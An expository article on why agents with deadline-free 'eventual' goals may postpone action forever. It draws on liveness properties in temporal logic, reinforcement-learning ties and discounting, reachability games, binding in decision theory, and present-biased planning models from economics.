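# Indefinite Deferral by Agents with Open-Ended Eventual Goals

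## What an eventual goal asks, and what counts as putting it off

Indefinite deferral is the endless postponement of a step that an agent can take and still intends to take. The problem arises for agents with an eventual goal, which is a goal met whenever some event happens, with no deadline. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a computer program, or a decision-maker that exists only in a mathematical model. Economists and psychologists study the related problem of procrastination, and computer scientists encounter indefinite deferral whenever they require a program to do something "eventually".

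A small example in Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* shows most of the difficulty. An agent's goal is for a certain button to be pressed, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

If W is a wait and P is a press, the histories that meet the goal are P, WP, WWP, WWWP and so on. The only history that fails is W repeated forever. No single wait is a mistake by the goal's standard, because infinitely many successful histories are still possible after it.

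### Planners, policies and the word "eventually"

A planner is an agent that compares courses of action by their consequences before it chooses. It chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives its action in every situation it can meet. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, distinguish policies that depend only on the present state from policies that depend on the whole history, and they allow both kinds to choose actions at random. Waiting to press the button leaves the state unchanged, so a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state must either press at once or wait forever. Pressing at the tenth step would require a clock or a memory, but pressing with probability 0.1 at each step requires neither. The chance that this random policy goes fifty steps without pressing is 0.9 to the power of 50, about half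 of one percent, and over an unlimited run it presses with probability one.

A reward is a number that measures how good a state is for the agent, and a cost is a negative reward, such as the effort of walking to the button. A discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward or cost once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a press worth 1 now is worth 0.9 one step away and about 0.35 ten steps away. If γ is 1, a press is worth the same however many steps away it is, as it is under a pure eventual goal.

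In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, logicians write "eventually P" as FP or ◇P. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defines ◇P as true of a sequence if P is true in at least one of its states (Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*). "Eventually pressed" is therefore true of a history whether the press comes at step three or step three billion.

### What a finite record can settle

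Computer scientists sort requirements on programs into safety properties, which informally mean that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of executions that have it.

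- P is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening has at least one continuation that satisfies P. In symbols: for every finite sequence α there is an infinite sequence β such that αβ belongs to P.

"No press before noon" is a safety property. A press at 11:40 violates it, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. "Eventually pressed" is a liveness property, because any finite record of waits, however long, can be extended with a state in which the button is down. Lamport (2019) uses the same argument in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* for the formula "x eventually equals 3". No finite record can therefore prove that an eventual goal has been violated.

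One press, however, is enough to establish success. Runtime verification, the practice of checking programs while they run, has a logic that captures this asymmetry. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes it as separating formulas that a partial record already makes true or false from formulas that remain indeterminate. The verdict on "eventually pressed" stays indeterminate until the press, then becomes true, and it can never become false. Safety properties behave the opposite way. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that a finite run can reveal a violation of a safety property but cannot, in general, establish that the program satisfies it.

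Ordinary instructions usually combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives a typical example, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". An observer can catch a system violating the first half but not the second, because success could still come later. With a time limit, such as "within k steps", the observer can also catch a violation of the second half if the limit passes without success. Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann (2019) study such bounded eventualities in *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems*.

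The one other way to learn that a system will never act is to know how it works. Lamport notes in the tutorial that someone who knows the algorithm behind an execution may be able to infer that it will never reach a given state, whereas someone who only watches cannot. Earlier, in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) called it meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, since the answer would take infinite observation and real systems do not run for ever. People want a program that finishes within, say, 100 years, and "eventually" only approximates that. The two positions are broadly compatible, since a proof that an algorithm never finishes is useful because it also rules out finishing within 100 years.

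A proof can establish that a planner with fully specified rules never acts, but an experiment can establish only that an agent postponed the step some number of times in a row, and the agent might still act later. For example, an agent that presses with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step will eventually press with probability one, yet it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a thousand-step test without pressing. If an agent's chance of pressing is the same at every step, a thousand steps without a press show that this chance is probably below about 0.3 percent per step.

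The same arithmetic limits what an agent can learn about its environment. Yang and colleagues imagine a learner with the goal "eventually reach state h", placed in one of two worlds. In both worlds, one action leads to h with a small probability p, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing changes. The worlds differ only in which action does which. The probability that the learner has seen either outcome after N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to zero for any N if p is small enough. They prove that, without prior assumptions about the environment, a learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after finitely many tries only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the agent has met the goal.

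### A test for deferral

Since nobody can watch an endless postponement, the practical question is which finite stretches of delay count as signs of one. A stretch counts as deferral when four conditions hold together:

1. The agent can take the step.
2. It still intends to take it.
3. It has learned nothing that makes waiting better.
4. It postpones repeatedly.

The condition on ability has a counterpart in the theory of programs. Lamport calls an action enabled in a state if the system could perform it there, and calls a run weakly fair to an action unless, from some point on, the action stays enabled forever but never happens. An agent that always waits at the button violates weak fairness, because it can always press the button and never does. Specifications for programs with several processes commonly assume weak fairness so that no process stays idle forever when it could act, but this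 assumption isn't built into a planner that makes its own choices.

The logicians Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in terms of simpler attitudes, and Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) restate their definition in simplified form in *BDI Logics*. An agent has an achievement goal if it prefers that something eventually be true and believes that it is false now. The goal is persistent if the agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or cannot succeed. A persistent goal is an intention if the agent also believes that some action of its own will bring the goal about. The definition sets no deadline, so at any moment in a long wait, the button agent can prefer that the button eventually be pressed, believe that the button is still up, and believe that it will press the button later.

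Some logicians have ruled out indefinite deferral by assumption. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, include an axiom named "No Infinite Deferral", under which an agent that forms an intention eventually gives it up. They credit Cohen and Levesque with a similar axiom. The axiom alone does not guarantee that the agent presses the button, because the agent can satisfy it by dropping the intention. Rao and Georgeff therefore add a rule of blind commitment, which makes the agent keep its intention until it believes it has succeeded. Together, the axiom and the rule imply that the agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. This describes an agent that does not defer indefinitely, but it does not explain what would stop a real agent from doing so. The axiom also sets no deadline, so no log of a real agent could show that the agent had violated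 it.

In a mathematical model, an observer can see the intention in the planner's current plan. With a person or software, the observer has to infer it from stated plans, to-do lists or preparations, and can be wrong.

The condition on learning separates deferral from sensible waiting. *Procrastination, depression and anxiety symptoms in university students* classes a delay as strategic when other tasks matter more or when the task needs further resources first. *Hooked and Distracted?*, a study of social media use and work, also counts a delay as functional if it lets crucial information arrive. If the button agent learns that an electrician is still connecting the wires and will finish at noon, it is sensible to wait until noon. If the wires are live at noon and the agent puts off the press to one o'clock and then to two without learning anything new, it has begun to defer. An agent that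 always finds one more fact worth waiting for is harder to classify. Each of its delays may look reasonable and yet it may never press the button, so an observer has to check whether the new fact really makes the agent more likely to achieve the goal.

The test does not require the delay to do harm, unlike the usual definitions of procrastination. The psychologist Piers Steel's definition, which *Procrastination Among University Students* calls the prominent one, covers only people who delay although they expect to be worse off for it. According to the lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin say that an agent procrastinates when it waits but a time-consistent agent, one whose preferences do not shift as time passes, would act. The button agent would not be procrastinating under either definition, because it expects no loss from one more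 wait and a time-consistent agent with the same goal would have no reason to press now either.

A single wait is weak evidence that an agent is putting off its goal indefinitely. Repeated waits are stronger evidence, but no particular number of them marks the point where delay becomes indefinite.

Three other failures also leave the button unpressed:

- Inability. Someone has locked the button in a cabinet, and the agent waits because it has no key. However long the wait lasts, it is not deferral.
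- Forgetting. A program restarts without its task list. It could press the button at any time, but no plan of its own mentions the button any more.
- Premature stopping. The agent reports the job as done and shuts down with the button still up. Rao and Georgeff mention an odd variety, the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent drops an intention because it believes that carrying it out will achieve the goal.

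Dropping an intention is not always a fault. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, as Meyer and colleagues summarise it, an agent properly abandons an intention once it has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has given up the larger intention behind it. An agent that stops because someone else has already pressed the button has done nothing wrong.

Even when all four conditions hold, we cannot tell from the repeated waiting alone what caused it. The goal may include no penalty for delay, so that pressing tomorrow counts exactly as much as pressing today. The agent's preferences may change over time, so that the effort of pressing matters more to the agent when the time comes than it did during planning. Or the agent may trust a later self to press, while that later self trusts the next one.

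## Goals that put no price on delay

If a goal doesn't penalize delay, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value can put the goal off forever. This can happen without any weakness of will, even if the agent's preferences never change, it knows exactly how its environment works and it makes no calculation errors. In some problems it happens because acting now and acting later have exactly the same value, and in others because acting later always has slightly more.

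### When pressing and waiting are worth the same

Suppose the button agent receives a reward of 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. The value of a state is the highest reward the agent can expect from that state under any policy. While the button is unpressed, the value is 1, because the agent can press it immediately.

Planners commonly score an action by assuming that the agent takes it now and behaves as well as possible from then on. Pressing scores 1. Waiting also scores 1, because the agent can press at the next step. A rule that picks any action with the highest score therefore allows both. After waiting, the agent is in the same state with the same two scores, so it may wait again. If it waits forever, it earns 0, even though every action it chose had the highest score. Waiting is worth 1 only if the agent presses later, and the rule never requires it to.

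The same gap shows up in the algebra. Let v be the value of always waiting. Since waiting brings no reward and changes nothing, the value now must equal the value one step later, which gives v = v, an equation that every number satisfies. The true value is 0, but an agent that starts from a guess of 1 will find no error to correct.

Whether and when the agent presses then depends on how it breaks ties. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, it presses at the second step on average. If it always takes the first tied action on a list, it presses immediately if "press" is listed first and never presses if "wait" is.

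The rule for breaking ties between equally good policies can make an agent delay as long as possible. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), which presents a theory of ideal agents with unlimited computing power, suggests choosing the policy that comes first in dictionary order. If 0 stands for waiting and 1 for pressing, and the button agent lives for five steps, the first successful sequence is 00001, so the agent presses at the last possible moment. If it lives for a million steps, it waits 999,999 times before pressing. If its life has no end, there is no first successful sequence, because adding a wait to the front of any successful sequence produces one that comes earlier.

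Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study control problems in which an agent must reach a target without first entering a forbidden region, such as an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision. They call a policy thrifty if it never gives up any of the value available to the agent, and equalizing if the agent eventually collects that value. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both. Always waiting at the button is thrifty, since after a thousand waits the agent is still in a state worth 1, but it is not equalizing, because the agent never collects that value.

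Much of planning theory can ignore the second condition. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists by assuming that every policy leads to the target or the forbidden region in finite time. An agent in such a problem cannot hold on to value forever, so a thrifty policy is optimal. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008), which traces the two conditions to 1965 work by Dubins and Savage, likewise studies a game in which every control strategy is equalizing. The button problem violates the finite-time assumption because the agent can wait forever.

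The same distinction arises in robot control. In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) call a strategy value-preserving if, among other things, it never takes the robot out of the region from which it can force success. A robot could meet that condition by circling inside the region. The strategies they recommend must also ensure that the robot reaches the goal, and every robot action in their games uses energy, so a run that never ends uses infinite energy.

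The button problem still has a good answer. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates the known result that, in a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy for eventually reaching a target that depends only on the current state. For the button, that policy is "press". An agent that compares whole policies will find it easily, because "always press" is worth 1 and "always wait" is worth 0. The tie appears only when the agent compares single actions and assumes it will act well afterwards.

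If an agent is judged by its average reward per step over an endless life, even whole policies can tie. Hutter points out that the agent can follow any policy for the first k steps, and the best policy afterwards, without changing its long-run average, because finitely many steps don't affect an average over infinitely many. This holds even if the agent wastes a billion steps.

Even a tiny risk breaks an exact tie, though. If the button has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step, pressing now is strictly better than waiting, and an agent that maximises its chance of success will press. But a risk that small will not make an agent press if it gains appreciably by waiting.

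### When every date has a better one after it

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock about a bottle of wine that improves forever. Whatever day the owner picks to drink it, the next day would have been better, but never drinking it is worse than drinking it on any day.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a numerical version. At each step, an agent chooses either action a, which gives no reward, or action b. The first time it chooses b, at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. If the agent lives for m steps, its best plan is to choose a at every step before m and b at step m.

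The agent waits longer as m grows. An agent that lives for ten steps waits nine times, and one that lives for a thousand steps waits 999 times. At any given step, every agent whose life extends beyond that step still chooses a. These plans therefore approach a policy of choosing a at every step. That policy earns 0, although an agent that switched late enough could have earned arbitrarily close to 1. Hutter summarizes this as "immortal agents are lazy" and warns that the same can happen if a designer discounts rewards and lets the discount factor approach 1.

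The problem arises in moving from long lives to endless ones. The best earnings, (m − 1)/m, approach 1 as m grows, but the best plans approach a plan that earns nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a paper on decision theory, calls this pattern a discontinuity at infinity. A sequence of choices, each apparently better than the last, converges on a choice far worse than their values would suggest.

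An earlier example in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that delays its reward by working, so "laziness" is an odd word for it. After k consecutive days of work, the agent may take k² days of holiday, and only holidays carry a reward. With a life of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. Shorter stretches of work are worse, since repeatedly working two days and taking four off gives it holidays for only two thirds of its life. As the lifetime goes to infinity, the agent puts off its first holiday indefinitely and its total reward is 0.

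Each day's work in this example earns a longer holiday, so an observer who watched for a year would see a diligent agent making steady progress. The agent still meets the test for deferral, because it could take a holiday on any day after the first and has learned nothing new about the terms since day one, when it already knew that more work would always earn a longer holiday.

Hutter's argument concerns an agent that knows the rules of its environment from the start. He expects AIXI, his ideal agent that has to learn them, to discover the holiday rule and then probably fail in the same way. He was unsure how much this matters in practice, and wondered whether any sufficiently large lifetime would do, for instance 2^(2^16). In the holiday problem, an optimal agent with that lifetime would work for about 2^32768 days before its first day off, which no one could live long enough to distinguish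 from working forever.

An agent can have reason to defer indefinitely even when its reward does not depend directly on the date. Brožek (2011) presents a well-known example in *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games*, where the player's only aim is to reach a target. The game amounts to climbing a ladder with no top. At each rung, the player either climbs to the next or gets off. A player who gets off at rung i tosses a fair coin i times and reaches the target if at least one toss comes up heads. The chance of success is 1 − 2^−i, or 50 percent at rung 1, 75 percent at rung 2 and about 99.9 percent at rung 10.

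Every rung has value 1, because the player can make the risk of failure as small as it likes by climbing further before it gets off and tosses the coin. But no strategy achieves 1, because getting off at any rung leaves some risk of failure, and climbing forever means never tossing the coin. The player therefore has no optimal strategy, even though it never has more than two moves and faces no opponent.

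Always climbing preserves value because the next rung is also worth 1, so it is another thrifty but worthless policy. Brožek contrasts this with an opponent who wants to keep the player away from the target, and who plays optimally if and only if every move preserves the value of the game. The opponent wins if the game never ends, so it only has to avoid mistakes, whereas the player has to reach the target.

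Brožek also proves that the player has an optimal strategy from every position if, for each positive number ε, only finitely many different values of at least ε occur among the positions. The ladder fails this condition because infinitely many of its values (0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on) are at least 0.5. Any game with finitely many positions meets it. Every physical ladder has a top rung, so a real player would have an optimal strategy, but it would be to climb all the way up first, which would take a very long time on a very tall ladder.

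### A costly step with only the cost discounted

An agent can face an endless run of better dates even when its situation never changes. Here is an invented example. The button agent values a press at 1, whatever the date. Pressing takes effort, which costs 0.5, and the agent discounts this cost by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. It does not discount the goal. Seen from step 0, pressing at step t is worth

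1 − 0.5 × 0.9^t.

Pressing is worth 0.5 immediately, 0.55 after one step, 0.83 after ten, and 0.94 after twenty. The value rises with each step of delay but never reaches its limit of 1. Never pressing incurs no penalty but achieves nothing, so it is worth 0.

At step 10, the agent repeats the calculation. Pressing now is still worth 0.5 and pressing at the next step is still worth 0.55, so it waits, and the two values will be the same ten steps later. Unlike a person who sincerely plans to start on Monday and changes their mind when Monday comes, the agent has not changed its preference, because it already preferred step 11 to step 10 at step 0.

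This separation depends on the numbers, however. If the penalty for pressing were 2 instead of 0.5, a press at step 10 would be worth about 0.30 when evaluated at step 0, which is better than never pressing, but −1 when evaluated at step 10. The agent would approve the plan at step 0 and reject it at step 10, so its preferences would also change over time. With a penalty of 0.5, pressing is always better than never pressing, and the lack of a penalty for delay is enough by itself to explain the waiting.

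Anyone who controlled the agent's permission to wait could exploit it. Suppose they charge it 0.04 for each wait. Paying the fee and pressing the button at the next step is worth 0.51, which is better than pressing now for 0.5, so the agent pays. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it keeps paying and never presses the button. Discounted at the agent's own rate, the endless fees total 0.4. Philosophers call a series of trades that are each attractive but together leave someone worse off a money pump. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* finds that agents in problems of this type are open to money pumps although their preferences show no obvious defect.

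Economists found the same structure in public health. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* considers what happens if analysts discount a programme's costs but not the lives it saves. As long as the number of lives a given amount of money can save does not fall too quickly over time, delay always improves the programme. Suppose a million dollars saves ten lives at any date, and money earns 5 percent a year. Banking the million for one year saves half a life more on average, and banking it for fifteen years saves about twenty lives instead of ten. Repeating the calculation in year fifteen again favours waiting. The paper treats this as an argument for discounting lives and money at the same rate, since discounting only money implies that a health service should never treat anyone.

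### Why not just pick a late date?

An obvious reply is that nobody needs the best date. In each of these problems some date comes within any chosen distance of the limit, so a planner can pick one that is good enough and stop worrying about the rest. The dates needn't even be very late:

| Problem | Value of acting at step or rung k | First k within 0.01 of the limit | Value of never acting |
|---|---|---|---|
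| Hutter's single reward | (k − 1)/k | 100 | 0 |
| Brožek's ladder | 1 − 2^−k | 7 | 0 |
| Press with only the cost discounted | 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^k | 38 | 0 |

This reply is right about policies. An agent with an eventual goal need not wait forever, and if it settled on one of these dates and kept to it, it would lose almost nothing. But the reply does not explain why the agent should act when the date arrives. At rung 7 of the ladder, rung 8 is better, and the agent's reason for climbing past rung 6 applies equally to rung 7. An agent that still takes the highest-valued action at each step will therefore wait past the date it chose.

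On the ladder, a designer can prevent indefinite deferral by giving the agent a threshold rule instead of having it maximise. If the rule is "Get off as soon as the chance of success is at least 99 percent", the agent gets off at rung 7. It doesn't need to remember any earlier plan, because its current rung shows how far it has come. The same rule works for Hutter's single reward if the agent can see the step number.

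That rule fails with the costly press. Pressing now is worth 0.5 at every step, so an agent that waits until pressing now is worth 0.99 will wait forever. Pressing at step 38 is worth 0.99 only when valued from step 0. To act at step 38, the agent has to remember when it started and value the press as it did then, even though its present calculation favours waiting one more step.

Choosing at random when to press does not solve this problem. An agent that presses with probability 0.001 at each step does not need to track time, and its policy has a value of about 0.995 at step 0. But when the draw comes out as "press", waiting one more step still looks better than pressing. The agent therefore has to follow the draw even though waiting looks better, just as it would have to with a set date.

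Philosophers have argued about whether an agent that cannot keep such a plan is irrational. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man in Purgatory. God offers him two later days in Heaven for one day in Hell, and he accepts because Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. God repeats the offer each evening. After n deals the man has spent n days in Hell and is owed 2n days in Heaven, so one more deal always looks like a gain, and he accepts every offer and spends eternity in Hell.

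Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each of the man's choices was rational but the pattern was not. People make decisions one at a time, they argue, so a standard that applied only to whole sequences could not lead anyone to choose differently on a particular evening. They emphasize binding, the power to commit oneself now to a later choice. If the man could irrevocably commit to exactly a thousand deals, he would end up with a thousand more days of happiness. In their view, a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

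Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and that we should reject it. On either view, the man in Purgatory needs something that the rule of taking the best available action at each moment does not give him. If Meacham is right, the rule is defective in these problems, whereas Arntzenius and colleagues hold that the rule is sound but some agents lack an ability they need.

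An artificial planner can bind itself simply by storing a plan and carrying it out without reconsidering. For example, a program that writes "press at step 38" into its schedule and never recalculates will press at step 38. If it instead recalculates its best action at every step, its earlier choice of step 38 doesn't bind it, however carefully it made that choice.

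## Present-biased planners

A planner can also defer indefinitely because its preferences shift as time passes. The best-studied shift is present bias, in which the planner gives current costs and rewards extra weight over all later ones. Economists and computer scientists have studied present-biased planners in simple mathematical models and found that they do worst with goals that carry no penalty for delay.

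### Akerlof's package

The standard example comes from the economist George Akerlof, who had a package to send. Every day other things seemed more urgent, so Akerlof resolved to send it the next day. It went out a few months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, turn the story into a model with three quantities:

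- c is the effort of shipping the package, which the planner pays once.
- x is the cost of each day that the package's contents go unused.
- b is a number above 1 by which the planner multiplies the effort of shipping if it falls today.

On any given day, the planner sees the burden of shipping as bc if it ships now and c + x if it ships tomorrow, because tomorrow's effort doesn't yet get the extra weight. It therefore waits whenever (b − 1)c is greater than x.

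Suppose c = 10, b = 1.5 and x = 2. Shipping today seems to cost 15 and shipping tomorrow 12, so the planner waits. The next day the comparison is the same, so the planner waits again. If the package has to go within 30 days, the planner ships it on day 30, after 29 days of delay that cost 58 on top of the 10 for shipping. A planner without the bias would compare 10 with 12 and ship on day 1.

Kleinberg and Oren's planner is naive, meaning it doesn't foresee its own bias. It waits on day 1 because it expects shipping on day 2 to feel like an effort of 10, but on day 2 the effort feels like 15. If there is no last day, this planner never ships, even though it loses 2 for every day it waits.

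Economists usually model the bias as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The planner counts today's costs and rewards in full and multiplies those t steps away by βδ^t, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is a number between 0 and 1 that applies equally to everything after today. Kleinberg and Oren's b is 1/β, so b = 1.5 corresponds to β = 2/3, and they set δ to 1 to isolate the bias. On day 1, β shrinks the costs of day 10 and day 11 by the same factor, so the planner prefers to ship on day 10. On day 10, β shrinks only the costs of day 11, and the preference reverses. A planner that discounted by δ alone would rank the two days the same way whenever it compared them.

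### When delay costs nothing

Under a pure eventual goal, x is 0 because the goal is equally well met on any day. The naive planner then waits whenever (b − 1)c is greater than 0, which is true for any present bias. With b = 1.001, for example, the perceived disutility of pressing the button is 10.01 today and 10 tomorrow, so the planner waits each day and never presses it if there is no last day.

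An unbiased agent is indifferent between pressing now and pressing later, so a coin toss can settle the choice. A present-biased agent strictly prefers to wait, and a coin toss matters only if the two options happen to balance exactly. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) gives an example of such a balance. Bob has reviews to write by Friday, which take 6 hours. Each day he can write them or spend 3 hours on a distraction and write them later, and he counts future hours at half their length. Writing now therefore seems to take 6 hours, and so does waiting (3 plus half of 6). If Bob tosses a fair coin each day, he has a 1/2 chance of finishing on Monday and a 1/16 chance of putting the reviews off until Friday, in which case he spends 18 hours in total instead of 6.

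The package model also gives the longest delay that a planner will tolerate. A delay of d days costs dx, and the planner prefers it to shipping now as long as dx is less than (b − 1)c. The limit on d is therefore

(b − 1)c / x.

In the example, this limit is 2.5 days, so the planner would accept a delay of two days but not three. If x falls to 0.1, the limit is 50 days, and if x falls to 0.01, it is 500. As x approaches 0, the limit grows without bound, and at x = 0 the planner would accept any finite delay. The formula gives the longest delay a planner would knowingly accept, but the actual delay can be much longer. The naive planner in the example waits forever, despite its limit of 2.5 days, because it repeatedly defers by one day.

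### Planners that foresee their own bias

A sophisticated planner knows that it will be just as biased tomorrow. Economists model it as a series of selves, one for each day. Each self chooses that day's action and correctly predicts what the later selves will do.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) shows how foresight can help. Suppose a report takes an effort of 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, and b, the weight on present effort, is 2. The naive planner waits on Thursday because 1.5 is less than 2, and again on Friday because 2.25 is less than 3. The sophisticated planner sees on Thursday that its Friday self will wait. It must therefore choose between 2 now and 2.25 on Saturday, so it writes the report at once. But foresight doesn't remove the bias. If Friday were the last day, the sophisticated planner would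 wait on Thursday too.

According to *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000), a sophisticated planner with no last day follows a cycle. It acts on a given day only if waiting would lead to a longer delay than it tolerates. In the package example it tolerates two days, so one consistent plan is to ship on day 1, or failing that on day 4, then day 7, and so on. On day 1, waiting would mean a three-day delay and a cost of 16, compared with 15 for shipping immediately, so it ships. Plans starting on day 2 or day 3 are equally consistent. The planner may delay a day or two but never defers indefinitely.

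The cycle gets longer as the loss from delay, x, shrinks, and it breaks down at x = 0. Suppose that completing the task brings a reward R, whatever the date, and that R is greater than bc. Today's self values acting now at R − bc, which is less than the R − c it would get if a later self did the task, but more than the 0 it would get if no later self did. Each self therefore acts if and only if no later self will.

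No pure strategy, that is, no plan that fixes "act" or "wait" for each day without using chance, can satisfy this condition. Here is a proof derived for this example, not taken from the literature:

1. Suppose the plan has "act" on some day, say day 5. It must then have "wait" on every day after that. But in that case no self after day 6 will act, so the plan must have "act" on day 6, which is a contradiction.
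2. Suppose instead that the plan has "wait" on every day. Then no self after day 1 will act, so the plan must have "act" on day 1, which is again a contradiction.

Randomising doesn't solve the planner's problem. If it acts with the same positive probability every day, some later self is certain to act, so today's self prefers to wait. If the probability varies from day to day, the chance that some later self acts is either 1 on every day or falls towards 0 over time. In the first case every self should wait, and in the second every self after a certain date should act. Both results contradict the probabilities assumed at the start.

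So this theory does not predict what a sophisticated planner with a pure eventual goal will do if there is no last day. If there is a last day, the planner acts only on that day, because every earlier self can rely on the last one to act. If the last day is later, so is the action, as with Hutter's long-lived agents.

The breakdown also appears in the limit as δ approaches 1. *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* (Asheim 2008) considers a task that costs 1 now and brings a benefit of 5 at the next stage, with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.8. Doing it now is worth 1, doing it one stage later is worth 1.2, and doing it two stages later is worth 0.96. If the sophisticated planner uses the same random rule at every stage, it acts with probability 1/2, because waiting is then worth exactly as much as acting. Applying Asheim's formula at δ = 0.99 gives a probability of acting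 of about 3 percent per stage and an average of 33 waits. The average rises to about 330 waits at δ = 0.999, and at δ = 1 the formula has no solution.

### How much naivety is enough?

Most people probably fall between the two extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a planner partially naive if it knows it will be biased later but underestimates how much. They model such a planner as expecting its later selves to behave like sophisticated planners with a milder bias.

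Suppose the planner in the package example has b = 1.5 but believes that its later selves will have b = 1.3. Those selves would tolerate a delay of one day but not two, so the planner expects them to ship on every second day. It therefore expects the package to go within two days if it waits now, and it waits because it tolerates that delay. It reasons the same way every day and never ships. If it instead believed that its later selves would have b = 1.45, it would expect them to tolerate two days, as it does, and so to ship on every third day. On some day it would then foresee a delay of three days if it waited, and it would ship.

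O'Donoghue and Rabin find that a partially naive planner facing a single task procrastinates forever if it expects its later selves to tolerate at least one period less delay than it tolerates now. They also prove that for any degree of naivety, however small, there is some task that the planner will never do. In the package formula, the planner's own limit exceeds the one it expects by (b − b′)c/x days, where b′ is the bias it expects to have. This gap is more than a day whenever x, the daily loss from delay, is less than (b − b′)c. A planner that believes its bias is 1.49 when it is really 1.5 will therefore never ship if x is less than 0.1. At x = 0, a partially naive planner can't form a consistent forecast, because it would be predicting the behavior of a sophisticated planner that has no consistent plan.

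Asheim objects that this kind of model is too sensitive to naivety. If the planner in Asheim's example believes that β will be 0.6 later when it is really 0.5, and expects its later selves to use a random rule, it predicts that they will act with probability 7/8 at each stage. It therefore strictly prefers to wait at every stage, and never acts. Any overestimate of β, however small, has the same result. Asheim proposes that a partially naive planner instead believes, with some probability p, that its present preferences will last into the next stage, so that it will carry out its present plan. Naivety then has a gradual effect. In the same example, the chance of acting at each stage falls from 1/2 when p is 0 to 1/3 when p is 1/4, and reaches zero only when p is 1/2. On Asheim's account, a planner with a fairly accurate view of itself is therefore slow but still finishes. O'Donoghue and Rabin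 thought strategies based on randomness unrealistic and set them aside.

O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that some people who repeatedly break their plans eventually see that the plans are futile, but suspect that they learn slowly and don't apply the lesson to new tasks. Christensen and Murooka (2019) give a reason in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*. In their model, learning about one's own bias takes up a period in which one can't do the task, and a biased planner can put off the learning too. It expects to learn and finish the task soon anyway, so it sees little harm in starting tomorrow. This can happen even when learning requires nothing but time, though only if the planner's later selves also disagree with one another about the future. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting they don't, so the planner puts off learning only if it has some further drawback.

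### More options and higher stakes

O'Donoghue and Rabin's main results concern planners that choose which task to do as well as when to do it. A naive planner picks the task with the greatest long-run benefit after subtracting effort. But whether it does that task today depends on how the effort compares with the benefit lost by waiting one more period. It can therefore choose a very valuable task and never do it.

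Their numerical example uses β = 0.6, δ = 0.8 and a completely naive planner. Suppose the only available task takes no effort and brings a benefit of 22 in every later period. Doing it now is worth 52.8 to the planner and doing it next period is worth 42.2, so it acts at once. Now add a second task, which takes an effort of 40 and brings a benefit of 40 in every later period. Doing the second task now is worth 56, more than the first task, but doing it next period is worth 57.6, so the planner waits. It makes the same choice in every later period, so adding the second task leads it to do neither.

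The same numbers show what happens when a goal becomes more important:

| Benefits per period (free task, costly task) | Best task now | Value of doing the costly task next period | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 20 | Free task, worth 26.4 | 19.2 | Free task at once |
| 22 and 40 | Costly task, worth 56 | 57.6 | Nothing, forever |
| 44 and 80 | Costly task, worth 152 | 134.4 | Costly task at once |

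Doubling the benefits makes the planner more ambitious, and the more ambitious plan is easier to put off. Doubling them again makes the planner act, because each period of delay now forfeits too much benefit. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a similar process keeps people from planning their retirement savings. Someone who would take the only investment plan on offer may, when offered many, keep putting off working out which is best.

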